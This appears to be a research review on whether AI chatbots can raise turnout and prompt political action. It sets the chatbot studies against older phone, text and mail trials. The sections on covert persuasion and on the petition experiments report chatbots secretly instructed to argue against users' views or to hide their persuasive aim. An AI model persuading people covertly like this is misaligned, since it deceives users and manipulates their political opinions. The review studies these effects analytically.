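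Callers using the standard script explained why the election was important and asked only whether they could expect the person to vote. Callers using the conversational script asked whether the person planned to vote, offered to look up the polling place, and closed with a remark about how good voting would feel. A third script added a request to think of one or two neighbours and encourage them to vote. Some people got a call about seat belts instead, and Ha and Karlan counted them with the control group because the two groups voted at about the same rate.

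| Script | Exchanges with the caller | Turnout, everyone assigned | Effect among those reached (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No call, or seat belts | | 62.8% | |
| Standard | 1 | 62.8% | 1.0 |
| Conversational | 2 | 63.7% | 3.3 |
| Conversational, plus neighbours | 3 | 62.8% | 1.3 |

The effects in the last column come from a slightly smaller sample, which leaves out large households and those whose members got different scripts, so they don't follow exactly from the turnout figures.

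Ha and Karlan conclude that conversational calls work better, but the evidence for this is weaker than it looks. The conversational script's 3.3-point effect is clearly different from zero, but the estimates for the conversational and standard scripts each have a standard error of about 1 point, so chance could account for the 2.3-point gap between them. Adjusting for age, sex and past voting shrinks the gap to 1.5 points. Ha and Karlan also compared 12 estimates from their own and earlier trials and put the advantage of high-quality calls at about 2 points, but only two of the 12, Nickerson's and their own, involved such calls.

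The researchers had also expected turnout to rise with the number of exchanges, but the result for the longest script didn't support this. They suspect that the request about neighbours distracted people from the request to vote. This is plausible, though the difference between the two longer scripts could be due to chance. Chatbot designers could still take it as a warning, because a chatbot can talk for as long as anyone likes, and they will be tempted to have it ask for several things at once.

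Practical information doesn't explain the result. Callers offered to ring back with the address of the polling place, but only about one completed call in 5,000 required it. If the conversational script really did better, the cause was probably something in the exchange itself.

### Recorded calls

Robocalls are the earliest mobilisation messages in which a machine makes the contact, dialling the number and playing a recording. In the Texas trial that Shaw, Green, Gimpel and Gerber published in 2012, the recording was an endorsement from someone the researchers considered a credible source. J-PAL's *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* gives the sample as 463,529 Republican voters.

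In one part of the trial, the researchers measured turnout by randomly choosing which households would get the call. In the other, they measured support for the endorsed candidate by randomly choosing whole precincts, the small districts in which officials count votes, because individual ballots are secret. The trial's registry entry, *Do Robotic Calls from Credible Sources Influence Voter Turnout or Vote Choice?* (Gerber, Green and Shaw, 2016), describes both effects as weak and statistically insignificant. The calls cost about five cents each, but J-PAL points out that even a cheap call is poor value if it produces no votes.

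The recorded voice was human and credible, so the trial doesn't show that people ignore machines. The recording also asked people to support a candidate, so the trial is a poor test of a plain reminder. Other recorded calls seem to have done slightly better. In Mann and Haenschen's five low-interest trials, the average effect was 0.58 points, with a 95% range from 0.08 to 1.09. Mann and Haenschen suggest that the calls may work by reminding people of the election.

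The disappointing results have at least three possible causes. People may hang up before they hear the message. They may listen but resent the machine. Or they may need a chance to answer, which a recording can't give them. Ha and Karlan favour the third explanation, attributing the failure of recorded calls to their lack of conversational tone and pace, but no trial here tests it against the other two. An AI caller would solve only the third problem. If people hang up as soon as they suspect a machine, the ability to converse won't help, and disclosing the AI at the start of the call could lead more people to hang up.

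### Emails and texts

Nickerson found in 2007 that emails from campaign groups did not raise turnout. Either explanation fits this result, because email is impersonal and people often leave it unread. But *Emails from Official Sources Can Increase Turnout* (Malhotra, Michelson and Valenzuela, 2012) reported that emails from election officials did raise turnout, which is harder for both explanations to account for.

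An election office is no more personal than a campaign group, so if official emails work better, the likely reasons are that people open them more often or trust what they contain. The first reason is a version of noticeable reminder theory in which the sender affects whether people notice the message. When an AI writes on behalf of an organisation, the organisation's name may therefore matter more than who or what wrote the message.

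Texts offer a cleaner test because nearly all of them arrive and most people look at their phones. Dale and Strauss (2009, *Don't Forget to Vote*) tested text reminders in a nationwide experiment with 8,053 people before the 2006 election. Being assigned to receive a text raised turnout by 3.0 percentage points, about as much as a volunteer's call. They concluded that social connection can help raise turnout but isn't necessary.

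Malhotra and colleagues objected that the texts weren't truly impersonal. Some recipients had registered in person with a student organisation, which took down their phone numbers. Others had registered on a website and agreed to receive texts. The text could have reminded people of that earlier contact, or made them feel that they had promised to vote. *When Does Increasing Mobilization Effort Increase Turnout?* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2016) raises a similar difficulty about follow-up phone calls. A second call comes closer to the election, but people may also respond to it because they feel they owe something in return for the first.

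Malhotra and colleagues therefore texted people who had no previous contact with the sender. They took mobile numbers from the voter roll in San Mateo County, California, and sent half of them a friendly reminder the day before the election. In the local elections of November 2009, 4.66% of the texted group voted, compared with 3.95% of the control group. In the statewide primary of June 2010, 9.75% of the texted group voted, compared with 8.89% of the control group. Turnout was so low because the study excluded anyone who had voted early. Addressing people by name made no difference in the 2009 trial.

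These are gains of 0.7 and 0.9 points, far below 3.0. Malhotra and colleagues argue that the effects are nevertheless comparable, because moving turnout is harder when almost nobody is going to vote. They use a probit model, a standard formula for yes-or-no outcomes:

P(vote) = Φ(a + bT)

Here Φ converts a score into a probability, T is 1 for people who got a text and 0 for everyone else, a sets the baseline, and b is the effect of the text on the score. In the 2009 data, a = −1.76 and b = 0.078, so a text raises the probability from about 3.9% to 4.6%. If a is 0.16 instead, which matches the 56.4% baseline in Dale and Strauss's trial, the same b raises the probability by 3 percentage points.

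The arithmetic is right, but it assumes that b would stay the same in a different election with different voters. Later trials suggest that it doesn't. Texts to strangers in national elections, where many more people vote, have raised turnout by an average of only 0.22 percentage points. VoteAmerica's *2016 "cold" SMS GOTV test results* reports that, in one large test, texts giving people their polling place and its opening hours raised turnout by 0.2 points, at a cost of $128 per extra vote.

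Texts to people who had agreed to hear from the sender raise turnout in national elections by an average of 0.68 points, about three times as much as texts to strangers. So the objection to Dale and Strauss's design was probably a good one, and some of the effect they found probably came from the earlier contact or from the kind of person who signs up for reminders. However, the uncertainty ranges around the two averages overlap. To settle the matter, researchers would have to randomise the earlier contact as well as the text, a design Malhotra and colleagues suggested.

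The data on past voting give noticeable reminder theory better support. A reminder should work on people who are close to voting anyway. In a minor election those are habitual voters, while in a bigger one they are occasional voters, because habitual voters need no reminding. In 2009, turnout among people who had voted in all four previous elections was 25.9% without a text and 42.0% with one. In 2010, as the theory predicted, the pattern switched: the text had no detectable effect on habitual voters but raised turnout by 2.3 points among people who voted only in major elections. But the 2009 result rests on 389 people, and a 16-point effect from one text is too large to take at face value.

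A more recent study shows that texts can get many people's attention, but it provides little evidence about their effect. In the 2024 study *Efficacy of Text Messaging in Activating Hard-to-Reach Voters*, Sweeney and Visnaw texted people in Rhode Island and Ohio whose registrations were inactive or due for removal. In Ohio, they texted 119,045 people, and the link in the texts received 24,065 visits, including repeat visits by the same person. By election day, 4.5% of those texted were still on the roll, compared with 3.7% of the rest. In Rhode Island, 10% to 11% of those texted had updated their registration, compared with 9% of the others.

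Sweeney and Visnaw didn't randomise. Their ethics board required them to text everyone with a usable number, so the comparison group was the people without one. Ohio had marked some of the registrations for removal because the voter had died or moved, and those people are presumably harder to match to a working phone. The two Ohio groups also differed in age by several years. These differences could easily have produced a gap of less than one point without any texts.

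### Messages from friends

Facebook's election-day message was unusual because software delivered it, but it could show people their friends. In the 2010 experiment on 61 million users, which Bond and colleagues published in 2012, most people saw a reminder to vote, a button for reporting that they had voted, and pictures of friends who had already pressed it. A small share saw the same reminder without the pictures, and another small share saw no message.

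According to voting records, the version with friends' faces raised turnout by about 0.4 points compared with either the version without faces or no message. The version without faces did no better than no message. This counts against the idea that a message only has to be noticed to work, since both versions appeared in the same place on the same page. But the groups that saw no faces were too small to rule out an effect of 0.2 points, and an ordinary text message raises turnout by only that much in a national election.

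Friends who write their own messages may raise turnout much more. Before the 2018 midterm elections, an app called Outvote helped its users text friends about voting and randomised part of the process. Schein and colleagues estimated in 2021 that a friend's text raised turnout by 8.3 percentage points among those who received one, with a 95% range from 1.2 to 15.3. They had to restrict the analysis to cases where users were likely to follow the app's suggestions and voting records were reliable, so the figure may not apply to everyone. But even the bottom of the range is about five times the average effect of a stranger's text in a national election.

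The channel is the same in both cases, so noticeability alone can't easily explain the difference. People may open a friend's text sooner, but they also care what the friend thinks and may expect the friend to ask about it later. This is the least favourable of the older findings for an AI that writes to strangers.

An AI could still help friends to contact each other. Campaigns already use automated messages this way. Before the 2022 midterms, Vote Rev Action Fund asked people in public places to pledge to remind up to five friends to vote, and 30,838 made the pledge. It later sent a randomly chosen share of them an automated text prompting them to keep the promise, but left them to ask their friends to vote.

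### An impersonal sender that can hold a conversation

In nearly all the older trials, only human senders could converse with recipients. A chatbot separates conversation from a human sender. Mann (2020), in *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?*, notes that a conversation with a computer is impersonal by definition, although people often perceive it as similar to talking with a person.

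If phone calls raise turnout because a person made the effort to call, a chatbot should do no better than a one-way text, which raises turnout by roughly 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points. If the conversation itself matters, a chatbot should add something for the people who engage with it, perhaps the 2 points by which good phone calls seem to beat ordinary ones. The phone trials tend to support the second explanation, because paid strangers did well when they talked in the right way, but those callers were all human and the people they called knew it.

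Whichever is right, few people may end up in a conversation. About 2.5% of those who received Malhotra and colleagues' texts replied, and in 2009 most replies were neutral, such as asking who was writing. A chatbot could answer that question, and a message that invites replies should get more of them. At a 2.5% reply rate, though, a conversation that raised turnout by 3.3 points among those who replied, as Ha and Karlan's best script did, would add only about 0.08 points to the text's average effect across all recipients.

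A trial comparing a chatbot with a one-way text would struggle to detect an effect this small. With turnout at 40%, it would need more than five million people in each group. Researchers would need far fewer if they used a placebo chatbot, which talks about something other than voting, and compared only the people who replied. To test whether it matters that the sender is a machine, they would need another group in which a person answers the replies using the same script.

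## Field trials in which a chatbot was the messenger

Resistbot, a political chatbot, was reminding people to vote several years before ChatGPT existed. Trials with its users are still the best evidence on how a chatbot's message affects turnout, although they predate the large language models behind ChatGPT and its rivals. Field research with newer chatbots has measured opinions, knowledge and self-reported voting.

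### Resistbot's reminders

Resistbot started in 2017 as a service that turned text messages into faxes to members of Congress, and it attracted many opponents of President Trump. In April 2019, Wisconsin held an election that included a close state supreme court race. Of 46,069 Resistbot users there, a randomly chosen group got a message from the chatbot that reminded them to vote, told them the location and hours of their polling place, and suggested that they make a plan.

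Mann found that assigning people to receive the message raised their turnout by 1.8 percentage points, from 22.3%. If the two groups were about the same size, the 95% range for this effect is roughly 1.0 to 2.6 points.

Resistbot had run similar experiments in 2018, which Mann also reports. The estimated effects in that year's run-off elections were 1.1 points and 0.5 points, and the second was not statistically significant. In the November general election, the estimates were 0.29 and 0.24 points. Those effects are tiny, but they are statistically significant because the experiments covered about 1.5 million users.

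Resistbot stood to gain from evidence that it gets people to vote. It gave Mann the data and paid less than $2,500 for the analysis. However, the contract guaranteed the right to publish the results whatever they were, and Resistbot didn't review the manuscript. The weak 2018 results appear alongside the strong one from Wisconsin, which makes selective reporting less of a worry.

### Why the effect was smaller in the midterms

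The most likely reason the results vary is that some elections got more attention than others. An April election for a state court is easy to forget, while the 2018 midterms were very hard to miss, especially for people who cared enough about politics to write to Congress through a chatbot. Run-offs probably got an intermediate amount of attention, and their results also fall in between.

The message seems to have mattered less to people in the November 2018 general election, presumably because the news, the campaigns and their friends had already told them about the election. Higher turnout leaves fewer non-voters to mobilise, but that alone doesn't seem to explain why the effect shrank. In Wisconsin, the message moved turnout from 22.3% to 24.1%, which corresponds to b = 0.06 in the formula that Malhotra and colleagues used for their text messages. With the same b, the message would have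 raised turnout by 2.3 points in an election where 60% of users voted anyway, and by 1.3 points where 85% did. The actual effect in November 2018 was less than a quarter of the smaller figure.

The drop from Wisconsin to the general election is about 85%, somewhat more than the 33% to 76% that Mann and Haenschen found for the common tactics. But nobody can randomise the kind of election, and other things changed too. The Wisconsin users came from one state, and Resistbot may have written a better message in 2019 than in 2018. The attention explanation fits the older evidence well, but the Resistbot results alone don't establish it.

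In the midterms, Resistbot did about as well as much simpler technology. Its effects were close to the 0.22-point average for texts to strangers in national elections, and to the three extra votes per thousand people called that Kling and Stratmann found for recorded calls in the 2014 midterms. But Resistbot's users had chosen to be in touch with the sender, and texts to such people have an average effect of 0.68 points. If being a chatbot gave Resistbot an advantage over an ordinary text, we would expect it to have beaten that average, but it fell well short.

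The Wisconsin result is hard to judge because there are too few trials of texts to willing recipients in low-interest elections to compare it with. It looks better against texts to strangers in such elections, at about three times their average effect, but the Wisconsin recipients were willing.

### What the Resistbot trials leave open

Resistbot's users had signed up for the chatbot and used it to contact their representatives. A message from it was closer to a reminder from an organisation they belonged to than to a text from an unknown number. As with Dale and Strauss's texts, the earlier contact may account for some of the effect, so the effect of an AI writing to people on the voter roll is likely to be closer to that of messages from strangers.

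The trials also had no group that got the message from a person, so we don't know whether a volunteer sending the same words would have raised turnout more. Users knew that Resistbot was a machine, and its message still raised turnout, which suggests that people don't just ignore a machine that asks them to vote. However, the people most put off by machines had probably never signed up for Resistbot.

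The trials also did not test whether Resistbot's ability to hold a conversation helped. They compared people who were sent a message with people who were not, so the whole effect could have come from reading a useful text.

The message combined elements that older trials tested separately. The reminder and polling-place details are plain information, while the suggestion to make a plan borrows from Nickerson and Rogers. But their callers waited for people to say when and where they would vote, whereas someone can read a suggestion without making a plan. A chatbot could have asked the three questions and responded to the answers, which would have been a better test of plan-making.

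### No turnout trial yet with a language model

No randomised trial published by early December 2026 appears to have measured how outreach by a language model affects turnout. Campaigns may have run some privately. CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026) describes campaigns experimenting with AI texting before the midterms.

Simulations are a poor substitute for field trials. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) recreated Facebook's 2010 election-day experiment with 19,785 simulated people, using language models as the voters rather than the sender. As in the real experiment, messages that showed friends' behaviour worked better than plain information. But they raised simulated turnout by an average of 5.6%, compared with about 0.4 points in the real experiment, and even plain information raised it by 1.2%. Such a simulation might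 help researchers choose which messages to test, but its effect sizes are more than ten times too large.

### Covert argument in an everyday chatbot

*Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) is the largest recent field experiment in which a chatbot tried to influence people politically, and it tested the effect on their opinions. The researchers built an assistant much like ChatGPT, which ran on two commercial language models and could search the web, write code and read documents. Participants first used it for four weeks for tasks such as planning trips, so that they would come to know and trust it. The researchers then randomly assigned 3,160 of them to three groups for another eight weeks.

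In the covert group, 1,422 people had an assistant secretly instructed to argue against their existing view of universal basic income, a regular, unconditional payment to everyone. It could raise the subject at most once per conversation, in a sentence or two, and only where it fitted naturally. The other 1,738 people had an ordinary assistant. At the end, 632 of these 1,738 had one conversation with a chatbot that argued against their view directly, while everyone else chatted about autumn.

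The researchers measured opinions in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary.

| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One overt conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| 95% range | 0.000 to 0.069 | 0.305 to 0.412 |
| Movement on a five-point scale | 0.05 | 0.49 |
| Change in support for a $1,500 monthly income (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |

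The one-point change in support for the monthly payment is indistinguishable from zero. The covert effect on the full opinion measure is barely statistically significant.

The result was weak partly because the assistant rarely got a chance to argue. Velez and colleagues had expected nearly everyone in the covert group to come across the subject, but after five weeks only a third had. They then added an economic news story to every participant's daily digest and put suggested questions about money and the economy on the home page. By the end, 60% had seen at least one mention, and the assistant had raised the subject in about 3.4% of the group's conversations. Without the changes, reaching 60% would have taken an estimated 11 more weeks.

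Rarity explains only part of the gap. The covert instructions made people 51 percentage points more likely to have their assistant argue its assigned side at least once. Dividing the covert effect by that increase, as researchers do with phone calls, gives about 0.07 standard deviations among those exposed, only a fifth of the overt effect. Repeated exposure didn't seem to increase the effect. People whose earlier conversations offered the most openings for persuasion had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for those with the fewest, but their opinions moved no more.

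A passing mention may be too weak. The sentences that named basic income totalled a median of 54 words per covert conversation and 212 per overt conversation.

Timing also favours the overt conversation, because the researchers measured its effect minutes later, whereas a covert mention might be weeks old. They had planned a second survey after four weeks but dropped it because the covert effect was so small, so nobody knows how much of the overt effect lasted. In an earlier test on the same platform, the researchers paid participants to discuss social media with an assistant that secretly favoured it. This shifted opinions by 0.168 standard deviations at first, and a shift of 0.101 remained three weeks later. As a rough estimate, if the overt effect on basic income faded at the same rate, it would fall to about 0.22, still more than six times the covert effect.

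Even these figures depend on people who agreed to use the assistant. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. Of these, 7,099 started the first survey and 4,423 enrolled, or about one in 1,100 of those emailed. The researchers paid them $2 for each weekly survey and, during the eight weeks of the experiment, $4 for every week with at least ten conversations. Signing up for months of surveys takes far more commitment than answering a text, so the enrolment rate doesn't predict how many people would reply to a chatbot. The low rate does support a warning from the disinformation researcher Ethan Porter, whom The Spokesman-Review quotes as saying that it will be very hard to get people to engage with such chatbots outside experiments.

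Participants had also consented to a study and knew that they might meet persuasive material. Some noticed it. The covert group rated the assistant as more biased and more inclined to persuade than the control group did, and was less willing to recommend it or keep using it. These differences were small, between 0.11 and 0.13 standard deviations, and the two groups sent similar numbers of messages during the experiment. Still, as with the angry calls about the Michigan mailings, persuasion may harm the sender in ways that the main measure doesn't capture.

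The experiment asked nobody to vote, sign or donate, so it is not evidence that chatbots fail to mobilise people. It does show that a chatbot will rarely discuss an election if it waits for users to bring it up. Only 0.7% of conversations on the platform concerned the 2026 midterms, although the experiment ended five weeks before them. Velez and colleagues also cite figures from Anthropic showing that elections and voting made up about 0.5% of American conversations with its chatbot, Claude, in late September.

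But a chatbot can send a reminder to vote without waiting for an opening, as Resistbot did, and the makers of a popular assistant could do the same. Because the participants came from voter rolls, researchers could repeat this design with a request to vote and check turnout in the official records. They would need a platform with many more users. With 3,160 users in two equal groups and 60% turnout, a trial could reliably detect only effects of about 5 percentage points or more, nearly three times the effect Resistbot had in Wisconsin.

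### Voter guides that people consult themselves

Some chatbots answer questions about an election without asking people to act. They could still raise turnout by making voting easier or more interesting.

Stanford Impact Labs' *Leveraging AI to Inform American Voters* describes an experiment with 2,474 eligible voters in California and Texas during the 2024 election. One group used an AI voter guide that took its information from Ballotpedia, a nonpartisan site about American elections. The other used whatever source of election information they preferred. People who used the AI guide reported a stronger intention to vote and less hostility towards the other party. The description doesn't give the size of either effect, and many people who intend to vote don't end up voting.

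A second experiment from the same election went further by asking people afterwards whether they had voted. In *BallotBot*, Ash, Galletta and Opocher enrolled 1,463 Californians in October 2024 and assigned each one of three ballot measures, on the minimum wage, rent control or criminal penalties. Half could question BallotBot, a chatbot that answered from the state's official voter guide, and the other half got the relevant part of the guide as a web page.

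BallotBot helped people find information. On questions whose answers lay deep in the guide, its users' accuracy was 13.7 percentage points higher than the other group's 75.7%. They were also about half as likely to be highly confident of a wrong answer, and they spent 80% longer looking into a question of their own choosing. A week later, without access to either source, the two groups did equally well on a similar quiz.

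After the election, 85.0% of the people with the ordinary guide said they had voted on their assigned measure, and 92.6% said they had voted for president. The figures for BallotBot users were 0.7 and 2.3 percentage points lower. Neither difference is statistically significant, with 95% confidence intervals of about −5.2 to 3.8 points and −5.8 to 1.2 points.

These ranges are too wide for the result to count as evidence that BallotBot has no effect. In presidential years, even good tactics tend to raise turnout by less than a percentage point, and over 90% of respondents said they had voted, which left little room for an increase. Ash and colleagues didn't check these answers against official records. Only 913 of the original participants completed the final survey, and those who dropped out were about four years younger on average. Dropout was similar in the two groups, so it probably didn't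 create a false difference between them, but it removed some of the people a voter guide might have helped most.

The results of the two experiments can both be true, because someone can finish a chatbot session keener to vote and then behave no differently three weeks later. The comparisons also differed. BallotBot was compared with an official guide that the researchers gave people, while the Ballotpedia chatbot was compared with whatever people would have looked at anyway. If reading any clear guide makes people keener to vote, that effect would show up only in the Ballotpedia experiment.

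A University of Toronto article by Macdonald (2026) reports on a Canadian trial of a voting-advice chatbot. The chatbot improved people's understanding of party positions on issues they cared about by about 13 percentage points, but had little effect on their party preference or voting intention.

The BallotBot trial also measured how many people return to a political chatbot when nobody is paying them. During the first survey, which paid 20 cents for each correct answer, everyone assigned to BallotBot used it, asking an average of about nine questions each. People had copied and pasted around a third of those questions from the survey. Three days later, Ash and colleagues sent everyone a link back to the source they had used. About 14% of the BallotBot group and 13% of the group with the ordinary guide returned to their source before the second survey.

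## Online experiments that gave canvassing techniques to an AI

Canvassers try to talk people into acting, whereas Resistbot only sent people a message and BallotBot only answered questions. The evidence on whether an AI can do what canvassers do comes mostly from online experiments with paid participants. These participants have already agreed to talk, so the results show only the effect of a conversation once it has started.

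### Signing real petitions

Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues ran their two petition experiments in September 2025 and March 2026. The petitions covered subjects such as voting reform, facial recognition and the treatment of mother pigs. Participants rated their support for one petition and for the organisation behind it, then had a typed conversation of two to ten turns with a commercial language model. They then rated the petition again and could sign it.

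About a fifth of participants, the control group, talked to a chatbot about a neutral subject such as recycling or artificial sweeteners. The rest talked to one instructed to get them to sign. These conversations raised signing by 12.8 percentage points among the 8,000 people in the first experiment and by 19.7 points among the 9,950 in the second. Participants in the first experiment could also give away part of a bonus of between 50p and £4, and the conversations also raised donations.

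The second experiment found a larger effect, but about half of the increase may have had nothing to do with its new strategies. The chatbot in the first experiment mostly supplied information, while the second used eight strategies chosen to prompt action. The second experiment also included some newer models and replaced two of the eight petitions. In that experiment, a chatbot that stuck to facts about the issue raised signing by 16.2 points, 3.4 more than the average in the first.

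The researchers instructed the chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade, and debriefed everyone afterwards. Hiding the aim may have helped the chatbots persuade. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) found that a short warning about AI persuasion roughly halved the change in people's views. In one of its two experiments, the measure of that change included a donation choice. But many of the petition signers may have guessed the aim. Velez and colleagues' participants rated the chatbot that openly argued about basic income 1.55 standard deviations more likely to be trying to persuade them than the chatbot that talked about autumn, yet the basic income chatbot still changed their opinions.

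The petition paper's methods section doesn't state whether participants knew their partner was an AI. Either way, the experiments can't show how much that knowledge matters, because everyone, including the control group, talked to an AI.

### Eight strategies with similar results

Several strategies in the second experiment are close relatives of the techniques in the turnout trials.

| Strategy | What the chatbot tried to do | Closest turnout technique |
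|---|---|---|
| Implementation intentions | Get the person to say when, where and how they would act | Plan-making prompts |
| Identity labelling | Describe the person as someone who acts on their values | "Be a voter" wording |
| Commitment escalation | Lead the person from shared values to a stated intention and then a promise | Pledges |
| Anticipated regret | Get the person to imagine how they would feel if they did nothing | |
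| Emotional activation | Arouse empathy and anger at injustice | |
| Issue information | Give facts and expert findings about the problem | Arguments for voting |
| Impact information | Show how individual actions lead to measurable results | |
| Combined | Use any of the above, or none, as the conversation went | |

All eight strategies increased signing, by between 16.2 percentage points for issue information and 23.7 for the combined strategy. That gap is partly due to chance. With about 1,000 people per strategy and signing rates near 50%, eight equally effective strategies would typically show a gap of 4 or 5 points between the best and the worst.

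The best strategy was therefore about one and a half times as effective as the worst. In Mann and Haenschen's pooled turnout trials, social pressure mail raised turnout about five times as much as other mail.

The eight strategies differed little partly because none of them used social pressure, which produced the widest differences in the turnout trials, or thanked people for what they had done before. The other turnout techniques don't clearly differ much either, although pledges did somewhat better than plan-making questions or identity wording. The differences might well have been wider if the AI could have shown people their neighbours' names on a petition, or told them that their neighbours would see theirs.

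People in the control group didn't discuss the petition, so each strategy's measured effect includes any effect of simply talking about the petition for several minutes with a chatbot that asks for a signature. The trials of "voter" against "vote" were much stricter because only a few words differed between the groups. The success of identity labelling here therefore doesn't restore confidence in the older finding. A chatbot that spends several turns describing someone as a person who acts on their values does far more than swap a verb for a noun, and it still beat plain facts by at most 7.5 points. A better control for isolating the strategies' effects would be a chatbot that mentions the petition, asks once for a signature and then talks about something else.

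The effect of paying people to read closely is less clear. Payment must have raised every strategy's effect, since people who ignore a message can't respond to it. It also removed one advantage of startling messages, which are more likely to be read when they come in the post. But Gerber and colleagues thought wording had made little difference in early turnout trials partly because people gave the messages so little attention. If so, paying people to read closely should have made the differences between strategies larger, but they were still small.

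A more convincing reason is that people could act almost immediately. A plan or a promise can't help much when the signing window appears minutes later on the same screen. Emailing the petition a week later would have tested plan-making and commitment more fairly.

Signing also took little effort, since it required only a name and an email address. Almost any decent prompt may be enough to get someone who already agrees with the petition to sign, so a stronger prompt would persuade few additional supporters. Voting takes more effort, so the strength of the reason should matter to more people.

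The combined strategy came first, which is consistent with the poor result of Ha and Karlan's longest phone script, because that script asked for a second action. The combined chatbot used several techniques to get one signature, so designers can mix techniques without adding requests.

Evidence from a working petition site is less encouraging, although the AI there helped people write petitions rather than asking people to act. In *Introducing AI to an Online Petition Platform Changed Outputs but not Outcomes*, Corpus, Gilbert and colleagues (2025) collected 1.5 million petitions from Change.org to study the site's "write with AI" tool. They used a difference-in-differences analysis, which compares changes over time in a group that gets something new with changes in a group that doesn't. As the title indicates, the tool changed the petitions but not their outcomes. A petition also needs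 people to read it, however it is written, and the British experiments supplied those readers.

### Changing minds and getting signatures

The chatbots that changed people's minds the most did not collect the most signatures. The correlations between the effects on people's views and on signing were close to zero, and the two effects appeared mostly in different people. This suggests that changing people's minds was not the main way to get their signatures.

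One reason is that gains in ratings and gains in signatures can come from different people. The researchers counted people as supporters if they rated the petition above 5 out of 7. Supporters have little room to move up the scale but may not have signed anything yet. Someone who moves from 2 to 4 has shifted more than a supporter could, but is still only neutral, and neutral people don't usually sign petitions.

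The split between supporters and everyone else is stronger evidence than the near-zero correlations, because it doesn't depend on ranking the strategies. Random error in the estimates pulls correlations towards zero, and the strategies' effects are so similar that there is little real variation to correlate.

Supplying information drove changes in opinion, as in earlier research on AI persuasion, but the researchers found no evidence that it drove action. Issue information ranked last of the eight techniques for signatures. A campaign that used an opinion survey to choose its chatbot's script could therefore easily pick one of the worst for getting people to act.

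The pattern among supporters fits noticeable reminder theory, in which reminders work on people who were already willing to act. The petition chatbots did much more than remind people, but they also got action mostly from people who didn't need convincing. This is one of the few older findings that experiments with language models have tested fairly directly using real actions, and it seems to hold.

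### AI against professional canvassers

The petition experiments had no human persuaders to compare with the AI. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) made that comparison for charitable giving in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They recruited 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children between 2016 and 2023. The canvassers earned £140 an hour, and the best could win prizes of up to £1,000.

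Participants had a typed conversation with either a canvasser or Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, usually for about ten minutes. They then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The AI had instructions to use concrete facts about what individual donations achieve, the impact-information strategy from the petition experiments.

Compared with a control group that chatted about something else, the AI raised the share of the bonus that people donated by 21.3 percentage points, or about 21p per person. The canvassers raised it by 6.6 points. Both figures are uncertain because the control group had only 341 people, and the 95% range for the canvassers is 1.5 to 11.6 points. The 14.7-point gap between the AI and the canvassers is less uncertain, with a range of 11.3 to 18.1, because it doesn't depend on the control group.

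Only part of this gap came from more people giving. The share of people who gave anything was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors also gave more on average. Each person can vote only once in an election, so the 6.0-point difference is the better figure to compare with effects on turnout.

The researchers didn't tell participants whether they were talking to a person or an AI, and didn't ask them to guess. The experiment therefore tests the AI's skill in a typed conversation, not the effect of participants knowing that they are talking to an AI.

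Some participants may have realised they were talking to an AI. The same paper includes three experiments on political opinions. In two of them, the AI's replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while those of elite debaters, including four world champions, averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly human length and speed, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like on a 100-point scale. If the AI in the donation experiment wrote in the same way, its style could have revealed that it was an AI, but it still raised more money than the canvassers.

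Length and speed also seem to explain much of the AI's advantage at changing opinions. Before the limits, it had a 4.1-point advantage over debaters who had trained against it for about eight hours. With the limits, the difference was 0.0 points (range −1.7 to 1.6). The average number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and across the human and AI groups, the number of claims closely tracked the effect on opinion.

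The same explanation may not cover donations. The petition experiments found no sign that information drives action, and Hackenburg and colleagues didn't run a slowed-down AI in the donation experiment. Having to type not only slowed canvassers but also kept them from using their voice or their presence at someone's door. In the turnout trials, visits had the largest effects on the people they reached, and an AI that does better than a canvasser in typed conversation has not been shown to do better than a visit. If length does matter for action, the AI would lose some of its lead in a text-message campaign, where few people want a 300-word reply.

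Participants' ratings of their partners may help explain why the eight petition strategies had similar results. The AI was supposed to concentrate on the impact of donations, but people rated it above the canvassers on all seven techniques that the researchers asked about. Its lead was 10.3 points for impact information, 12.6 for commitment and 15.0 for plan-making. The AI may have used several techniques at once. If the petition chatbots did the same, the eight groups' conversations differed less than their assigned strategies did. But the researchers point out that people who feel convinced may give their partner high marks for everything.

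In September 2026, about four and a half months after the conversations, the researchers gave participants another £1 and the same choice. They could no longer detect an effect from either the AI or the canvassers. The gap between the two effects was 1.4 points, with a range from −2.2 to 5.0. Effects on opinions lasted somewhat better. Over a median of ten months, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9, while the human persuaders' effect fell from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to detect.

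A mobilisation message can still work if its effect fades over months, since the effect only has to last until election day. The most useful time to measure it would be a few days after the conversation, about as long as people wait between a campaign call and the election. The researchers measured donations immediately and then months later, so the effect could have lasted a fortnight or disappeared by the next morning.

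The follow-up also provides evidence on whether participants were just doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that this is a poor explanation for opinion changes that last for months. Their argument doesn't apply to donations, because the effect on donations didn't last. Giving did cost participants real money, but at most £1, which they had just received from the researchers.

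Another limit is that the experiments used strangers. Texts from friends appeared to raise turnout far more than texts from strangers, and the researchers doubt that the AI would also have an advantage over people the recipient already knows and trusts.

### Deep canvassing by bot

Ordinary canvassers deliver a message and ask for a commitment. Deep canvassers spend more of the conversation listening, exchanging stories and encouraging the voter to see things from someone else's point of view. The method aims to change attitudes, usually towards a group that faces prejudice, and relies heavily on qualities that people tend to think of as human.

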